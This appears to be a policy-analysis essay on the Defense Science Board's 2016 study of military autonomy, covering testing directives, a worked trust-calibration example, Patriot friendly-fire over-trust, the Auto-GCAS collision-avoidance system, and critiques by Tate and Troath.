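The Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons are closer to Recommendation 4 than to Recommendation 1. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 edition that the Board had reviewed. The new edition requires verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

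The directive applies only to weapon systems, however, and the Board expected most military uses of autonomy to be non-lethal. What counts as a weapon system is also becoming less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the directive's test requirements would clearly cover software that runs only in a command post.

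The 2023 edition was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. Annual reviews fit the Board's view that oversight must keep pace with the technology, though a learning weapon could change many times between them.

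The White House also ordered standardized methods for testing AI in national security, due within 120 days, and plans for a test range. Another provision aims to stop companies from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help prevent unannounced updates from invalidating earlier test results. All three measures support the Board's recommendations.

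The same memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for supplying the most advanced models "without delay". The Board also wanted speed. The department later asked it to look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient, which led to the Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Faster testing is consistent with the 2016 study if the time is saved by using simulation and starting early, but not by skipping tests.

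In December 2024 the department issued a manual for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in early 2025 it published a guidebook for developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. The Board had called for specialized guidance in Recommendations 3 and 4, but it had also criticized the division between developmental and operational testing, which the separate documents preserve.

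A staff cut at the operational test office conflicts more directly with the Board's recommendations. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size, to remove functions he considered redundant. The Board had wanted this office to lead the development of new methods for testing software that learns, and continuous testing produces more results to review than a single test before fielding. The military services conduct most operational tests themselves, so the order did not cancel those tests, but it left fewer people outside the services to check them.

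## Whether design and testing can produce the right level of trust

Testing can show how far a system deserves trust, but people may still rely on it too much or too little.

### A worked example of calibration

Suppose software labels sonar contacts as mines or harmless objects. It is right 95 percent of the time inside its envelope of competence and 60 percent of the time outside it. A human analyst working alone is right 85 percent of the time in both conditions. Normally 80 percent of contacts fall inside the envelope, but an enemy who litters the seabed with unfamiliar debris can push half of them outside. These invented figures give the following results:

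| How the analyst uses the software | Correct labels, normal conditions | Correct labels, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never relies on it | 85% | 85% |
| Always relies on it | 88% | 77.5% |
| Relies on it only inside the envelope | 93% | 90% |
| Tries to do so, but misjudges 30% of contacts | 89.1% | 84.8% |

The calibrated analyst in the third row relies on the software for 80 percent of contacts in normal conditions. An analyst who relied on it for a random 80 percent would be right only 87.4 percent of the time. Since both rely on the software equally often, the calibrated analyst's higher accuracy comes entirely from knowing when to rely on it.

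Always relying on the software is worse than ignoring it when fewer than about 71 percent of contacts fall inside the envelope, as happens under attack. An analyst could still form that habit through months of good results in normal conditions, when it looks sensible.

The third row assumes that the analyst can always tell which contacts are inside. In the last row the analyst gets this right 70 percent of the time, which is enough to gain from the software in normal conditions but not under attack. The table also gives all errors equal weight, although missing a mine is usually worse than investigating a rock.

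Telling people how accurate a machine is may not be enough to produce the right level of trust. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could accept a label or check a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. Students who did not know about the less accurate drone gave all four similar trust ratings. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback rated the less accurate one lower, but did not perform better.

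Experienced operators may do better. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which one unreliable drone did not reduce fighter pilots' trust in the others. One of the researchers cautioned that the result needed replication.

### Over-trust in the Patriot system

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The batteries also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

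Patriot was one of the first American systems able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight, according to a psychologist who began working with it in the late 1970s and recalled its history for the think tank CNAS (2017). It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq, eleven years before the Board's study of autonomy. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, the task force wrote that the operating protocol had been "largely automatic" and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". The task force thought that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 2003 the batteries also had to tell friendly aircraft from missiles, and SpaceNews reported that the task force concluded the crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

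Training had also weakened the crews' ability to catch mistakes. Patriot control officers had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Besides over-trust, the task force blamed poor identification equipment and the Army's inability to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors, both of which could have misled even a skeptical crew. The crews relied on the software largely because of the protocol and training the Army chose. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, summarized the Army Research Laboratory's two main recommendations, which were to redesign the automation around effective operator control and to reconsider how much expertise the crews needed.

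### How fighter pilots came to trust a collision-avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness. Development began by 1983, and the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of aviation safety slides. The Air Force fielded it on the F-16 in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves by the system.

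The designers had three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. To learn what pilots would consider interference, they had pilots fly toward terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. The engineers compared the moment when pilots pulled up with the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. The system had to act in the short interval between the two.

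Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each. The designers intended the system to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crashes that had occurred in the past. The pilots trusted it mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in tests. They liked the familiar escape maneuver (a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity) and the two arrows on the display that move together as the system prepares to act.

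Lyons and colleagues warned that these successes could lead to over-trust. A pilot who believed the system would always prevent a crash might fly more aggressively, and the arrows could help the pilot do so by showing how close to the ground the aircraft could go. The same display could therefore improve one pilot's calibration and worsen another's. The interviews explain why test pilots accepted the system but did not measure whether their trust matched its reliability.

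Auto-GCAS makes one kind of maneuver in one kind of emergency, so under the Board's definition it is closer to an automated system than an autonomous one. Pilots can learn its limits much more easily than a crew could learn the limits of a machine that makes its own plans.

### Tate's case against "building in" trust

The Auto-GCAS engineers relied on repeated trials with pilots, which fits Tate's (2021) objection to much of the language about trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate argued that there are several kinds of trust, held by different people, and that developers cannot build any important kind into a machine through design and testing alone.

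An operator needs to rely on the machine at the right times, which depends partly on training and familiarity. A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorize its use. Congress needs a reason to pay for it, and the public needs to believe that it serves national security within ethical limits. Evidence that persuades one group may not persuade another. For example, when American Airlines resumed flying the Boeing 737 Max, it publicized that the captain's wife was on board. Tate noted that this might reassure passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

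Trust also changes after a machine enters service. Wang and six coauthors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights with an optionally piloted aircraft and described how both people's trust and the level of trust they required varied with conditions.

Tate defined a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It dependably performs its intended task well when people use it correctly.
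2. It dependably avoids undesirable behavior when people use it correctly.
3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly.

Tate's third condition goes beyond the Board's idea of trustworthiness, which concerned only the machine. Under his definition, a machine is untrustworthy if its intended users cannot use it properly. His example was software for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but not in ordinary practice. Patriot also failed the third condition in 2003, whatever the quality of its software.

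Tate proposed using assurance cases instead of talking about building trust. An assurance case is a set of explicit, evidence-based arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. It specifies who has to be convinced, of what, and with how much confidence. Testing supplies the evidence. The machine's explanations are useful only if they help people rely on it appropriately or support a claim in the assurance case.

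A commander might need to know that the mine hunter marks a mined strip as clear in fewer than one in 1,000 searches over sand. The case could cite simulated searches, sea trials that check the simulation, and exercises in which crews noticed and acted on a false position. This evidence would not justify using the vehicle over rock. Similarly, a case for running Patriot automatically during heavy missile attacks would not have covered running it when friendly aircraft were in the sky. Writing out the conditions makes such gaps easier to see.

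Safety and cybersecurity specialists already use assurance cases, and international standards bodies have adopted them. Tate did not compare projects with and without them, so his paper does not show how much they improve decisions. A developer can write a one-sided case, and the evidence in a case can go out of date as the system learns. An operator who receives an alarm during a mission also needs a usable display and practice, as Tate recognized, because a document written for the commander will not help in time.

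His objection applies only partly to the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. The Board separated trust from trustworthiness and listed several groups whose trust mattered. It also asked for joint rehearsals and for monitoring during use, so it did not think design and testing were enough. But it said its recommendations were "intended to build trust", and it did not specify what evidence each group would need, or how much.

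Recommendation 9 would create an executive committee of senior officials from the military services and defense agencies. The committee would oversee the development and fielding of autonomous systems, make sure that money was available, and ensure "an integrated approach to building trust". The Board took the model from a committee that had managed stealth technology. A practical weakness is that the committee could easily count the systems it had fielded but would have no comparable measure of whether people's trust was justified. It would also be responsible for both promoting these systems and making sure they deserved trust. If an assurance case were required before each major decision, the committee could examine it and an independent reviewer could challenge it.

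### Troath's objection: trusted for what purpose?

Even a crew whose trust in a weapon matches its reliability could use it in an unjust war. *Trusting technology to wage war* (Troath, 2024) examined American, British and Australian military documents, including the Board's study, and quoted the study's statement that trust is "core" to wider adoption. Troath argued that the language of trust helps to promote military autonomy and draws attention away from the political questions of whom armed forces will use it against and for what purposes.

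The documents often assume that the technology will be trustworthy. For example, the Royal Australian Navy's strategy states that the navy "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". Many also contrast their own country's ethical development of the technology with that of less scrupulous adversaries. Trust then becomes a design problem, and solving that problem seems to justify using the machine.

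Recommendation 10 gives this criticism some support. In it, the Board told officials to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy". Every autonomous program would have a communications plan describing its safeguards, such as security measures and audit trails, and would regularly engage the public to build confidence that the department was following treaties and its own policies. The Board suggested starting with lessons from the Army's programs for destroying chemical weapons. It did not say that public objections might lead the department to cancel a program or restrict its use. It also described changing the "policy, legal, and cultural framework" as one of the most important parts of speeding up adoption.

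The study said that autonomous behavior must conform to policy and that only people should be able to change a mission's parameters or rules of engagement. It also cited the legal principles of military necessity, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, which partly answers the question of whom autonomous systems may be used against. But these limits mostly govern how forces fight, and they do not settle whether a government should start a war or whether cheaper, safer weapons would make it more willing to do so.

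The Board said it had grappled with the difficult question of whether autonomous systems that save lives could make the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives", but none of its 26 recommendations addresses this. That is partly because the Board was assigned to find out what hindered wider use, and elected leaders are better placed to decide on war. Still, a lawmaker deciding whether to fund these systems would need to consider the question, and could not answer it with evidence that the systems are reliable.

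Troath acknowledged that the article did not trace how the language of trust affects policy decisions or military practice. The documents show what officials emphasize, but officials might have made the same decisions if they had written about "reliability" instead. The criticism is also weaker for the many non-lethal uses the Board had in mind, such as planning supply deliveries, although these can also support a war.

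### Whether distrust is what limits adoption

The Board predicted that, without trust, the military would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases. Auto-GCAS suggests that the relationship between trust and adoption is more complicated, since pilots resisted the system but the Air Force fielded it after the designers had dealt with the pilots' main complaint. Its long development does not show how much of the delay came from distrust and how much from engineering.

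An institution may also adopt a system that its members don't use, since F-16 pilots can switch the system off. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system more useful were much more likely to use it. Perceived usefulness differs from trust, however, because a pilot may trust a system to work and still see little need for it.

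Greater trust would not remove several other obstacles that the Board names in its own recommendations. The Defense Department had long struggled to specify, buy and test systems that depend mainly on software. It could train specialists but had trouble keeping them when companies also wanted to hire them, so in Recommendation 7 the Board proposed dedicated career paths, retention incentives and exchanges with industry. New systems also needed money and senior advocates, and projects developed by central offices had often been difficult to hand over to the services.

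The ten demonstration projects give a similar picture. Many had to solve problems other than distrust:

- **Drones for small ground units.** The small Raven drone took two soldiers to launch, and larger drones often arrived too late. The Board proposed a team of at least ten drones that would organize themselves, for $40 million over three years.
- **Mobile sea mines.** Existing commercial underwater vehicles generally lacked the speed to intercept a ship and might not carry a large enough warhead.
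- **Automated response to cyberattacks.** Officials first had to settle who had authority over the system and express the legal limits in a form that software could use.
- **Surveillance aircraft that analyze their own video.** Cameras were producing far more data than communication links could carry.

A successful demonstration could still change the minds of people who distrusted autonomy for lack of experience, but whether it made their trust more accurate would depend on what they saw. The surveillance project aimed for a better than 90 percent chance that the data the aircraft sent back would include information about a target. An exercise that met this goal might impress commanders, but they would also need to know when the aircraft was likely to miss a target. They would learn more from a demonstration that included failures than from one designed only to succeed.

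Urgency can also lead the military to field systems before it has good reason to trust them, as it did in Iraq and Afghanistan. The 2016 study praised the rapid purchasing during those wars, in which developers and users often worked together and kept adjusting equipment as the enemy changed tactics. It also noted that missile and cyber defense may require autonomy because people cannot react fast enough.

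The Board's prediction is therefore most plausible when people are free to refuse a system and have another way to do the job. The Board's exception for extreme cases could cover much of a major war, when commanders may have to rely on machines they have had little chance to test or learn to use.
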